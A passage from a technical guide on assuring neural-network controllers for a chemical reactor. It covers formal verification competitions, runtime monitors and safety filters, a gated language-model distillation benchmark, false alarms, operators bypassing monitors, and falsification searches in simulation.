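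2. *x₁* + *x₂* − 1 also lies between −1 and 1, so the second "max" adds between 0 and 20.
3. The opening *y* therefore lies between 40 and 90.

This covers all of the infinitely many pairs of readings without listing any. The result is correct but too pessimistic, because the opening never exceeds 70%, which it reaches at *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 0. The first term is largest when *x₂* is 0 and the second when *x₂* is 1, but the method bounds each term separately, as if both could reach their maximum together. So the rule is true for the whole region, but the method fails to prove it.

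The method does better in a smaller region. If both inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.7, the first term adds at most 30 × 0.2 = 6 and the second at most 20 × 0.4 = 8. The calculated bounds are 40 and 54, which are wider than the true range of 40 to 50 but still show that the rule holds. If the plant's engagement conditions kept both readings between 0.5 and 0.7, this calculation would be enough to prove the rule.

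Verification software gets tighter bounds in two ways. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how their tool replaces each nonlinear step with straight lines above and below it, which keeps track of how each term depends on the inputs. In the example, max(0, *z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2 when *z* lies between −1 and 1. Substituting this for both terms gives

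$$y \le 55 + 25x_1 - 5x_2$$

which is at most 80. That is better than 90 but still not enough. The tool's other technique is to split the region wherever the bounds remain inconclusive and try again on the pieces. Even plain intervals succeed if the square is cut into three strips:

| Range of *x₂* (*x₁* from 0 to 1) | Interval bound on *y* | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
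| 0.5 to 1 | 75 | 65 |

The three strips cover the whole square, so the rule now holds everywhere. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

With 200 readings, cutting every range in half would again produce 2^200 cells, so tools for larger networks usually split on the hidden units instead, handling the cases where a unit is on and where it is off separately. The reactor's network has 128 units, which in the worst case still gives too many combinations to check, but in a small region most units stay on or stay off throughout and need no splitting. A tight envelope therefore leaves out cases and makes the remaining ones easier to prove.

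A cap can keep a valve below 75% without a proof. Proofs are more useful for rules that link the network's moves to its readings, such as never closing the coolant valve further while the tank is above 94 °C. A company can also rerun the same proof after each retraining, which is much less work than another HAZOP.

### How large a network

An annual competition tests verification tools on common problems. Each problem pairs a network with a rule, and a tool settles it by proving the rule or finding an input that breaks it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams working on 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in an extended one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets in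 the main track. The 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems.

The largest network in the main track with complete results is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 rules for this network, but each rule covered only small changes to the pixels of one picture, and controllers need proofs over wider regions. The oldest set of problems concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Some of its 186 problems once took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

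A third set comes closer to the reactor. Its networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from several sensors sampled over time, so they have 400 to 800 inputs and at least 60,000 adjustable numbers, more than the reactor's network has. Seven tools settled all 62 problems. However, some of the rules fix most of the inputs and vary only two to 16, whereas a HAZOP team would want every reading to vary across the envelope. The results therefore suggest that the reactor's network is not too large to verify, but not that a proof over the full envelope would succeed.

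The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which made one error. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, made none. A plant could reduce this risk by running two unrelated tools. Ladner and colleagues also set a longer-term goal of having tools output proofs that separate software can check.

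### How long a loop

A proof about the tank's temperature has to include the plant, because a rule about the valve does not by itself establish anything about the temperature. The tool starts with a set of possible states, calculates every output the network could produce in those states, and works out every state the plant could reach one step later. That set becomes the starting set for the next step. Each step overestimates the reachable states a little, and these overestimates compound.

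A separate competition covers such closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 problems, including vehicles, pendulums and aircraft but no chemical plant. No controller has more than 1,000 hidden units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Most proofs cover between 10 and 50 control steps. The longest covers 500 steps of a cart balancing a pole, and the tool completed the proof only after each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original starting region. The problems were the same as in 2025 and the results were essentially unchanged, although one tool was considerably faster.

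One verification problem that nobody has fully solved involves a spacecraft that must limit its speed as it docks. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of possible states calculated by one tool kept growing until it was too large to be useful. Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot steering around an obstacle, the same tool took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and about two seconds to verify one whose training had allowed for uncertainty in the state.

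The reactor's controller takes one step a minute, so 50 steps cover 50 minutes. That is long enough for a complete loss of cooling, which reaches the trip in 20 minutes, but too short for a small mismatch, which takes ten hours to drain the tank. The reactor's network also has 200 inputs, far more than any controller in the competition.

Engineers can avoid counting steps by proving that every state in a region leads to another state in the region, because the plant then stays there indefinitely. In the heat balance, with the caps in place, a tank above 90 °C can warm by at most 0.2 °C in a minute, so only a tank already above 94.8 °C could pass the 95 °C edge of the envelope in the next minute. For the upper edge, it is enough to prove that the network keeps the ratio of feed to coolant at or below 1.06 whenever the tank is between 94.8 and 95 °C, since the tank would then cool toward 94.2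 °C. A matching rule covers the lower edge.

Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems of this kind, in which a network marks the safe states of a control system and the tool has to show that the system never leaves them. The systems had two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples in the other six. This kind of proof is probably the most promising for a slow process like the reactor, if a few variables describe it well enough.

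### What the proofs assume about the plant

The closed-loop proofs in the competition assume that the engineers know the plant's equations and that the controller receives the plant's full state. Only one of the 12 problems adds an error term to the equations, and that term is at most 0.0001. Small differences in the assumptions can change the result. For a single pendulum, three tools modelled the controller as updating its output every 0.05 seconds and holding it in between, and all three proved that the system obeys the rule. The fourth modelled the same network and pendulum with a controller that responds continuously, and found a run that breaks the rule.

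Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertain values in a correctly structured model from doubt about the structure itself. A proof can cover uncertain values if engineers give them ranges. Suppose deposits gradually reduce the heat that the reactor's cooling surfaces transfer. With the caps at 110% feed and 90% coolant, a loss of only 5% brings the worst case up to the trip temperature. To allow for a 15% loss, the engineers would have to tighten the caps to about 104% and 96%, which leaves the network little room to save anything.

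A wrong model structure is harder to allow for than an uncertain parameter, because there is no range to widen. A proof based on the crude heat balance, for example, would be mathematically valid but would not apply to the real reactor. Process models can also drift over time, which CISA lists among the risks of AI in plants, so a proof that was sound at startup may not stay sound.

### States and readings that the conditions miss

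Engagement conditions can only test what the plant measures, and nobody directly measures the state of a catalyst. If the catalyst loses activity, feed arrives faster than it reacts, and the tank can sit at 90 °C with every reading normal while unreacted material builds up. The plant has left the region the engineers intended, but no engagement condition fails. At Moerdijk, the catalyst's composition had changed in a way that no instrument would have shown.

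Engineers can sometimes calculate a quantity they cannot measure. Brandner and Lucia's reactor model includes a limit on the adiabatic temperature, which is the temperature the contents would reach if all the unreacted material reacted with no cooling. A similar limit on the invented reactor would catch the build-up of unreacted material that the thermometer misses. But the calculation needs an estimate of how much unreacted material is in the tank, so its accuracy depends on the measurements and the model used to make that estimate.

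Wrong readings raise a similar problem. If the tank's thermometer sticks at 90 °C while the contents warm to 105 °C, the engagement conditions are still met and the network stays in control. A proof about the valves still holds because it covers every set of readings in the region, including false ones, but the conclusion about the tank fails because it assumed the readings were right. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses the verification of controllers that have only an approximate estimate of the state. If the thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, engineers can prove the rule with that error included and move the edge of the envelope inward to match, but this allowance does not cover a stuck thermometer.

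The conditions should therefore use different sensors from the network wherever possible, and test both that each reading is in range and that the readings agree with one another. The caps are the restriction most robust to faulty readings, because they limit the valves without using any readings.

### Handing over at the edge

When a condition is no longer met, another controller has to take over, usually the old PID loop or an operator. This tends to happen at a bad time, because a fault has often pushed the plant out of the envelope. If the coolant pump has failed and the feed is at its cap, the tank warms by 1.1 °C a minute, which leaves less than 14 minutes between the handover at 95 °C and the trip. The PID loop can't help by opening the coolant valve, so somebody has to cut the feed.

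The PID loop also has to be ready to take over. If its output has drifted to fully open while it was disconnected, it will flood the jacket with coolant as soon as it is reconnected. Engineers normally prevent this by continually resetting the loop so that its output matches the valve's actual position. The changeover is then smooth, but the loop starts from the network's last move, which may be the mistake that caused the handover. Starting from a fixed safe position avoids that but makes the flow jump suddenly.

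Control could also switch back and forth every few minutes if the tank hovers around 95 °C. The usual remedy is a gap between the two thresholds, so that the network loses control at 95 °C and regains it only after, say, ten minutes below 92 °C.

The team can treat the handover as a separate node and apply the guide words to it. "No" means that the network keeps control, and "late" means that it gives up control after the plant is past recovery. "Other than" would include handing over to a loop in manual mode, so that nothing controls the valve. The team can list these few entries in an hour. The human side is harder to judge. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance ends by stressing human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. But operators who have watched a network run the reactor for a year will have had little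 practice at running it themselves, and they will have to take over when it is hardest to run.

### Start-up and shutdown

Keeping the network out of start-up and shutdown is the easiest restriction to justify, since simulators tend to be weakest there. The Process Improvement Institute estimates that most major accidents happen outside steady running, so this restriction also limits what the others can achieve. Even a perfect proof of the network's behaviour in steady running would leave those accidents as likely as before, and the plant still needs a full HAZOP of its start-up procedure, whether people or software run it.

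The exclusion also needs a clear definition of when start-up ends. A tank that operators have just warmed to 88 °C and filled to 70% meets every numerical condition in the list, even if most of the feed has not yet reacted. The reactor's conditions therefore include an hour of steady running, which an operator in a hurry may be tempted to override first.

Batch plants cannot use the exclusion in the same way, because a batch reactor fills, heats, reacts and empties every few hours and never reaches steady operation. They would need separate conditions and caps for each phase, or a design like Brandner and Lucia's, in which the engineers fix the order of the steps and the network sets only the values.

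## Checking controller outputs while the plant runs

Fixed caps have to be strict enough for the most dangerous state the plant could reach, and they apply in every other state too. On the reactor, they kept the network from raising the feed above 110% of normal even when the tank was at 85 °C and could safely have taken more heat. A runtime monitor checks each move against the plant's current state just before the move reaches the valves, so it can allow a move at 90 °C and block the same move at 105 °C.

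### Controller, monitor, switch and fallback

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and two colleagues presented at a control conference in 1998. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test complicated new controllers on systems where a failure could do harm, and update control software safely while the system ran. A learned controller poses the same problem because it may outperform a conventional one but comes without a guarantee.

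On the reactor, the four parts would work like this every minute:

1. The network takes in its readings and proposes openings for the valves.
2. The monitor calculates whether the plant would stay safe if the valves moved there.
3. A switch passes the proposal to the valves if the monitor accepts it. Otherwise the switch connects the valves to the fallback controller.
4. The fallback controller, which might be a PID loop or a fixed sequence of valve moves, brings the tank back to 90 °C. A return rule sets when the network may resume.

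The fallback does not have to run the plant well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between the two controllers fundamental to Simplex. On the reactor, the fallback could waste coolant and spoil the batch, as long as it got the tank back to 90 °C and held it there. But the fallback also limits the network, because a Simplex design can let the advanced controller operate only within the region from which engineers have shown that the fallback recovers (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, 2026).

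A switch discards the whole proposal even when a slightly smaller move would have been fine. Safety filters instead apply the safe move closest to the proposal. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) does this by solving a small planning problem at every step. In a common form, which *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) presents as a special case of MPC, the computer looks for a sequence of moves $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ that solves

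$$\min\ \lVert a-u_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_n\in\mathbb{X},\quad u_n\in\mathbb{U},\quad x_N\in\mathbb{T}$$

Here *a* is the network's proposed move, 𝕏 is the set of safe states, 𝕌 is the set of moves the valves allow, and 𝕋 is a smaller set of states in which the plant can stay indefinitely. If a safe plan can begin with *a*, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the nearest move that can begin a safe plan. The condition on the last state $x_N$ rules out a plan that ends at 109 °C with the valves still heating the tank.

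If a disturbance pushes the plant outside the safe set, the planning problem has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism that softens the limits so that the filter can steer the plant back. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also requires a fallback for when the optimization itself fails. On the reactor, the fallback would take over the valves whenever the calculation did not finish within the minute.

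### Three checks on the same move

Suppose the engineers widen the caps and let the network set the feed and coolant valves anywhere from 30 to 80% open. A simplified heat balance keeps the arithmetic short. The temperature changes by 0.1 °C a minute for each percentage point by which the feed valve's opening *F* exceeds the coolant valve's opening *C*:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=0.1\,(F-C)\ \ \text{°C per minute}$$

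Like the earlier balance, this calculation leaves out the tank's level and how the reaction speeds up as it warms, but it gives a heating rate more than three times as high.

The simplest monitor checks each valve separately against fixed bounds. A feed opening of 80% and a coolant opening of 30% both pass, but together they heat the tank by 5 °C a minute, which takes it from 90 °C to the trip at 110 °C in four minutes.

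A joint check limits the gap between the two openings. If the limit is 20 points, the monitor rejects 80/30 (feed 80%, coolant 30%), and the tank can never warm by more than 2 °C a minute. But the check doesn't use the temperature, so it also rejects 80/30 in a tank at 85 °C, where the extra heat might help, and passes a gap of 15 points at 109 °C. Even a tank at 90 °C would reach the trip temperature after ten minutes at the permitted 20 points.

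The third check simulates what would happen if the fallback had to take over. Say the fallback takes one minute to have any effect and then moves each valve by 20 points a minute, closing the feed and opening the coolant. The 30–80% limits apply only to the network. If the network has left the valves at 80/30, the next three minutes are:

| Minute after switching | Feed | Coolant | Temperature change |
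|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | +5 °C |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | +1 °C |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | −3 °C |

The tank therefore warms by another 6 °C after the switch, so the fallback has to take over before 104 °C to keep the tank below the trip temperature.

A monitor that simply waited for 104 °C could still be too late, because it makes a decision only once a minute. If it accepted 80/30 at 103 °C, the tank would be at 108 °C by the next check and would peak at 114 °C. It has to test the state that the proposed move leads to. With a gap of *d* = *F* − *C* points, where *d* is positive, the monitor should accept the move only if

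$$T+0.1d+\big[0.1d+0.1\max(0,\,d-40)\big]<110$$

The first 0.1*d* is the temperature rise during the proposed move, and the bracket is the rise after a switch to the fallback one minute later. For 80/30 the total is 11 °C, so the monitor must reject that move at 99 °C or above.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review this method under the name model predictive shielding. The computer simulates one more step of the learned controller followed by the fallback. It accepts the step only if the whole simulated path stays safe and ends in a region where the fallback can hold the system. They call the states from which the fallback manages this its recoverable set. The three checks often disagree:

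| Proposed feed/coolant, tank temperature | Separate bounds | Gap of 20 at most | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/30 at 90 °C | Pass | Reject | Pass (peak 101 °C) |
| 80/30 at 100 °C | Pass | Reject | Reject (111 °C) |
| 60/45 at 108 °C | Pass | Pass | Reject (111 °C) |

At 100 °C, a Simplex switch would hand the reactor to the fallback controller, while a safety filter using the same rule would only trim the move to about 78/32. If the network kept proposing 80/30, the filter would allow a smaller gap between the two values every minute, and the tank's temperature would rise by about half the remaining distance to the 110 °C trip each time. The temperature would never quite reach 110 °C in the simulation, but on a real plant a small error would trip the reactor. Engineers would therefore set the filter's limit several degrees below the trip.

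The 104 °C figure depends on how the fallback works and how accurate the thermometer is. If the fallback took two minutes to have any effect, it would have to take over before 99 °C. If the valves moved at 20 points a minute instead of jumping, the tank's temperature would rise by about 8 °C after the switch, and the figure would be just under 102 °C. If the thermometer could read 3 °C low, the monitor would have to act at a reading of 101 °C.

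### What the team still has to list

The monitor applies the same test to every move, whether a move such as 80/30 came from an untested combination of readings, a bad retraining run or a programming mistake. The HAZOP team therefore needs a complete list of hazardous states rather than a list of every set of readings to which the network responds badly. It also needs a sound model of the plant and a fallback that has had its own HAZOP.

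A monitor protects only against the states it has been set to avoid. If the only such state is "above 110 °C", the network can hold both valves at 80% for hours, because the gap between them is zero and the predicted temperature never changes. The tank then overflows if the product valve is nearly closed. The network can also output 30/80, which cools the tank by 5 °C a minute. The rule allows this too, although the reaction may stall and let unreacted feed build up.

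One fallback may not be enough, because a fallback that always cuts feed and opens the coolant would chill the cold tank further. Jäger and colleagues studied mobile robots that switch among several trusted controllers to recover as well as they can in the current situation. A plant could do the same, but the team would then have to study several fallbacks and show that switching between them is safe.

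Listing hazardous states is much closer to ordinary HAZOP work than listing a network's errors is. The list is probably short, and the consequences column of an existing worksheet holds most of it. The list can still be incomplete. At Moerdijk, a monitor built on the mistaken belief about the catalyst would have approved the warm-up that led to the explosion. A monitor is complete relative to its hazard list and its model, the kind of completeness Ladkin described.

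An error in the model moves the takeover point. If the tank actually warms by 0.12 °C a minute per point instead of 0.1 °C, the rise after the switch is 7.2 °C, and the fallback must act before the tank reaches 102.8 °C.

The fallback controller needs a HAZOP that starts from the states in which it will take over. An ordinary HAZOP of a PID loop considers how the loop responds to a fault while the tank is near 90 °C, but a PID loop used as a fallback may take over at 103 °C with the feed valve wide open.

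A failed coolant pump also leaves the fallback with less cooling than the monitor assumes. If the feed valve starts at 80%, the tank warms by 8 °C in the first minute, then by 6, 4 and 2 °C in the following minutes as the valve closes, 20 °C in total. The fallback would have to take over before the tank reached 90 °C, its normal operating temperature. A monitor that calculates from the coolant valve's position would still wait until 104 °C to switch to the fallback, and the tank would peak at 124 °C unless the independent trip stopped it. Measuring the coolant flow would let the monitor detect the failed pump, but by then the tank might already be too hot for the fallback to recover.

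### The distillation benchmark

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, July 2026) describes the most detailed published test of such a monitor on a process. The test uses a standard simulated distillation column with 40 stages. Every five minutes, the learned controller, a large language model, proposes new purity setpoints for the two product streams, and conventional MPC then moves the valves.

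A safety gate with no learned parts tests each proposal before it reaches the MPC. It copies the current state of the simulated column, runs the copy forward 30 minutes with the proposed setpoints and checks the result against nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and valve ranges. If any limit fails, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last accepted setpoints and records how far the prediction was from each limit. It also blocks a proposal if the simulation gives no result.

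Rosenthal ran the gated model at four operating points, with four feed disturbances and one undisturbed case, ten times each. The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590 of them:

| What the gate blocked | Blocks |
|---|---|
| A proposal away from the product specification, which the gate replaced with the specification | 318 |
| The specification itself, which the gate replaced with the same value | 221 |
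| The first proposal of a run, with no earlier setpoint to fall back on, so the run ended | 51 |

A badly placed limit caused 534 of the 590 blocks. The target purity for the column's top product and its upper safety limit were both 99%. After a disturbance, the MPC tended to settle 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above the target, which the gate counted as a violation. At one operating point with low feed, this mismatch stopped all 50 runs at the first proposal, although the model had behaved well there without a gate. Rosenthal concludes that the target has to be slightly inside the safety limit, and that engineers should design the two together.

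The gate also missed the start of a slow failure. After a rise in feed, the language model sometimes treated the disturbed purity as its new target and moved the setpoint along with the drifting column. The gate simulated each proposed setpoint as if it would stay in place for 30 minutes. The early steps were small, and all nine limits held under that assumption. The danger came from the sequence of later proposals, which the gate did not simulate, so it began blocking only when the drift was well advanced.

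At the worst operating point, the gate cut the median accumulated purity error from 6.40 to 0.49, compared with roughly 0.38 for conventional MPC over a wider set of tests. But the column never returned to its specification within the hour, because the last accepted setpoints had already drifted. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions cut the number of runs with this failure from six in ten to none. A recoverability check on the reactor could also miss a drift if the temperature stayed normal while unreacted feed built up over many small moves.

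Rosenthal reports that the gate caught 100% of unsafe proposals but warns against reading much into this, because "unsafe" here means that the gate's own simulation predicted a violation. The gate also had a more accurate model than would be possible for a real plant. It ran its predictions on a copy of the simulated column, so its model was exact except for disturbances that had not yet begun.

When the feed fell by 20% at the normal operating point, the accumulated error was 0.20 for the language model alone, 0.06 with the gate and 0.02 for MPC with fixed targets. The gate reduced the error by removing the language model's influence, since it blocked 11 of the model's 12 proposals in every run. The ungated model beat MPC at bringing the column to specification from an unusual starting point, with about a third of the error in the worst runs, but its worst-run error was about ten times MPC's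 when holding the column steady against disturbances.

### Other measured results

Few monitored controllers have run on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Every three minutes, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses how to run two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. If a buffer tank's temperature goes outside 45–85 °C during production, a programmable logic controller switches back to the old rule-based control, and the agent resumes once the tank is back in range.

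This fallback acts only after the plant has crossed a limit. That is reasonable for a hot-water tank, where a reading of 44 °C means a poor heat supply, but not for a reactor that keeps warming after the switch. The agent ran stably for three days, at a cost of 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 for the rule-based controller. Its supply temperature averaged 3.5 °C below target, compared with 1.1 °C for the rule-based controller. In simulation the agent had been clearly better on both measures. The two real runs started from different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how misleading a simulation model can be. Engineers had calibrated this one on factory data, and its energy totals over two days were still 5–6% off.

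Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tested a correction layer on a simulated polymerization reactor that can run away at about 365 K (92 °C). The layer is itself a neural network, which predicts a penalty for each action and nudges the action to reduce it. On a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best runs of the conventional controllers in the training data, the layer raised a weak controller's average score from 39.5 to 71.3 and a strong one's from 92.0 to 92.3. During startup, it lowered the strong controller's average from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1.

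The name "safety layer" overstates what this design does. The layer predicts the distance from the setpoints, but it neither blocks a move nor checks that the reactor could recover from one. Durkin and colleagues also compared two versions of the layer. The version with more accurate predictions controlled the reactor less well, and the two often differed on whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. A HAZOP team would have to treat a monitor like this as a second learned controller that, like the first, has no list of errors.

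*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback differently, deciding once, before a controller starts work, whether to deploy it, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, the plant stays on PID or MPC. In simulations of a paper machine and a standard chemical plant benchmark, 4.4% of the controllers it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It chose to deploy or reject 88.6% of controllers. The guarantee applies only to a stated mix of 70% normal and 30% stressed conditions, so someone still has to decide which stresses to include. Because the decision comes before startup, the method cannot stop a bad control move later.

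### False alarms

A monitor that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. If it blocks one good move in 10,000, it will interrupt the network about 53 times a year. If the network makes one dangerous move a year, about 53 of every 54 interventions will be unnecessary.

The recoverability check causes part of the problem because it tests whether the fallback could rescue the plant, not whether the network would have kept it safe. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot that had to get down a hallway while a faster obstacle passed through. Three filters left the robot's ordinary controller in charge for 28.8%, 55.3% and 87.5% of the steps. With the first two, the robot kept retreating to a refuge and never reached its goal. The third, called gatekeeper, tries many possible switching times instead of assuming that the fallback must take over after one more step.

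The same thing can happen on the reactor. Suppose that at 99.5 °C the network proposes 80/30 for one minute and would then reverse the valves to 30/80. The one-step check rejects this because the temperature would peak at 110.5 °C if the fallback took over after the first minute. A longer search would accept it, since the tank would be back at 99.5 °C after two minutes and the fallback could take over then. But until then, the reactor would be safe only if the network did reverse the valves. Relying on that may be reasonable for a robot with a simple controller, but not for a network whose responses the monitor is there to guard against.

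Engineers can also explicitly choose what fraction of dangerous states to miss. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned agent runs an electricity network, and software calculates how uncertain the agent is about each action. Engineers collect a set of critical states and set an uncertainty threshold so that only a tolerated fraction of them, say 5%, score below it. Any action that scores above the threshold goes to a conventional optimizer. Lowering the 5% also sends more harmless states to the optimizer. The 5% applies only to states like those the engineers collected, so this threshold again depends on a good list.

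Training with the filter in place can reduce the performance lost to its interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that an agent trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained directly under hard safety constraints. This removes only the loss from adding the filter after training. If a weak fallback makes the filter stricter than necessary, the network will learn to work well inside a region that is smaller than necessary.

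### Repeated switching

When a controller keeps pushing a plant toward a limit and a filter keeps pushing it back, the plant can oscillate near the limit, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured chattering on a small drone flying close to a boundary. With a standard filter, which minimizes only its next correction, the drone swung by 16.3 cm on average. With a filter that took the next ten corrections into account, it swung by 3.6 cm. Pizarro Bejarano et al. point out that chattering can itself cause a violation, because the filter's guarantee rests on a model that may be wrong for such rapid changes.

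A switch on the reactor could produce a slower version. If the network kept proposing 80/30 and resumed control as soon as the tank was below 90 °C, the tank would swing between the high 80s and about 107 °C every seven or eight minutes. The monitor would work correctly each time and the trip would never act, but the product would be ruined and the valves would wear out.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, use fixed rules to limit valve movement in a controller for chilled-water valves in hotels. A command can move a valve by at most 10 points every five minutes, and another rule holds the valve still for three control steps and ignores changes below 2%. If the violation rate reaches 60%, the software automatically restricts the network to giving advice. That threshold might be tolerable in a hotel, but it is too high for a chemical plant. The controller has so far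 run only in shadow mode on 104 units, where the software logs its commands without carrying them out.

Such rules can also delay corrective action. Holding a valve still for three minutes at 80/30 would heat the reactor by 15 °C. On a plant like this, the hold should apply only when control returns to the network, and the fallback should be able to take over at any time.

### Operators who disable monitors

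Each needless intervention causes problems for the operators, such as a spoiled batch or a manual restart. Switching off the monitor prevents these problems, and on most days nothing bad follows. Operators are most tempted to switch it off when it intervenes often, which tends to be when the plant is running close to its limits. A monitor that is off for 2% of the year could therefore lose much more than 2% of its value. With a gate like Rosenthal's, a crew at the low-feed operating point could have run the column only by bypassing the gate or moving its limit.

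Measurements of how often this happens would be useful, but Lademann and colleagues do not even report how often their fallback took over. They warn that operators may stop accepting a learned controller that behaves very differently from the familiar rules. Their agent ran the heat store constantly and left one of the two power units idle. Crews may welcome the monitor if they already distrust the network, but find it a nuisance if they have come to rely on the network.

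One remedy is to wire the switch so that the network can control the valves only while the monitor is running. An operator who turns off the monitor then gets the fallback instead of an unchecked network. The operator could still, less noticeably, raise the monitor's limit, for example from 104 to 108 °C, after which 80/30 would take the tank to 114 °C. The worksheet needs a row for that, and another for a monitor that keeps approving moves based on a reading that stopped updating an hour ago.

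## Searching for failures in simulation

A runtime monitor catches a bad move only once the network has proposed it on the plant. Engineers can look for bad moves earlier by connecting the network to a simulated plant and varying the conditions until something goes wrong. They call such a directed search falsification, because the aim is to show that a stated requirement is false. They don't have to guess which of the 200 readings will cause a bad move.

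*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating the probability of failure. A HAZOP team needs both, because finding failures adds causes to the worksheet, and a probability would fill in the likelihoods that the team cannot supply during the meeting.

### A search on the reactor

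A search goes like this:

1. The engineers write the requirement as a formula over time.
2. They decide which conditions may vary in the simulation, and how far.
3. A program scores each simulated run by how close it came to breaking the formula.
4. An optimiser compares the scores and picks new conditions that should score lower. It repeats this until a run breaks the requirement or the budget runs out.

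The formula usually uses signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. "The tank stays below 110 °C throughout a 12-hour run" becomes

$$\varphi=\Box_{[0,720]}\,(T<110)$$

The square means "always", and the numbers beside it give the period in minutes. A diamond means "eventually", so engineers can also require that whenever the tank passes 100 °C, it is back below 95 °C within 15 minutes:

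$$\Box_{[0,705]}\big(T>100\rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,15]}\,T<95\big)$$

The score, which engineers call robustness, is for the first formula simply the smallest margin during the run:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 720}\,\big(110-T(t)\big)$$

A run that peaks at 97 °C scores 13. A negative score means that the run broke the requirement.

Suppose the feed can arrive up to 10 °C warmer than normal and the coolant supply can be anywhere from 20 to 30 °C. Suppose also that the network picked up a bad habit in training. It keeps the feed flow normal, but it cuts the coolant flow by 1% of normal for each degree that the feed is too warm, and it does nothing else. A full tank holds two hours' worth of feed, so each extra degree in the feed warms the tank by 1/120 °C a minute. If *d* is the extra warmth of the feed and *S* is the temperature of the coolant supply, the crude heat balance for the reactor settles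 at

$$T=S+70\,\frac{1+d/120}{1-d/100}\ \ \text{°C}$$

A search might then run as follows:

| Run | Feed above normal | Coolant supply | Peak temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 °C | 22 °C | 97.3 °C | 12.7 |
| 2 | 4 °C | 26 °C | 101.3 °C | 8.7 |
| 3 | 8 °C | 26 °C | 107.2 °C | 2.8 |
| 4 | 10 °C | 27 °C | 111.3 °C | −1.3 |

About 6% of the combinations in these ranges break the requirement, so random guessing would also find a failure, after about 17 runs on average. Real searches are much harder because conditions change during a run. If both disturbances could change every hour, describing a 12-hour run would take 24 numbers. Testing every combination of three values for each number would take about 280 billion runs.

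The search in the table works because the score falls steadily as the feed warms. If the network behaved well everywhere except in one small region, where it shut the coolant valve, the optimiser could find that region only by chance, because the scores outside it would not indicate where it was.

Requirements that mix units can also mislead the optimiser. Suppose the tank must stay below 110 °C and less than 90% full. At 90 °C and 70% full, the margins are 20 degrees and 0.2 of a tank. The usual score is the smaller number, so the optimiser would try only to raise the level until the temperature came within a fraction of a degree of its limit. Dividing each margin by the normal range of its measurement fixes this, but Corso and colleagues note that engineers may not know that range beforehand.

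If one run of a detailed plant model takes hours, the optimiser can search a fast approximation instead. For example, *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits approximate equations to the system and uses optimal control to find inputs that break the requirement. Engineers then have to repeat the run on the full model, since the failure may occur only in the approximation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model to do the search.

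### Found failures and empty searches

Run 4 proves that this network violates the requirement on the simulated plant, and anyone can rerun it to check. The simulation uses the same network software that would run the real plant, so the network would respond to those readings in the same way there. The predictions that the real plant would produce those readings and that its tank would reach 111 °C depend on the accuracy of the plant model.

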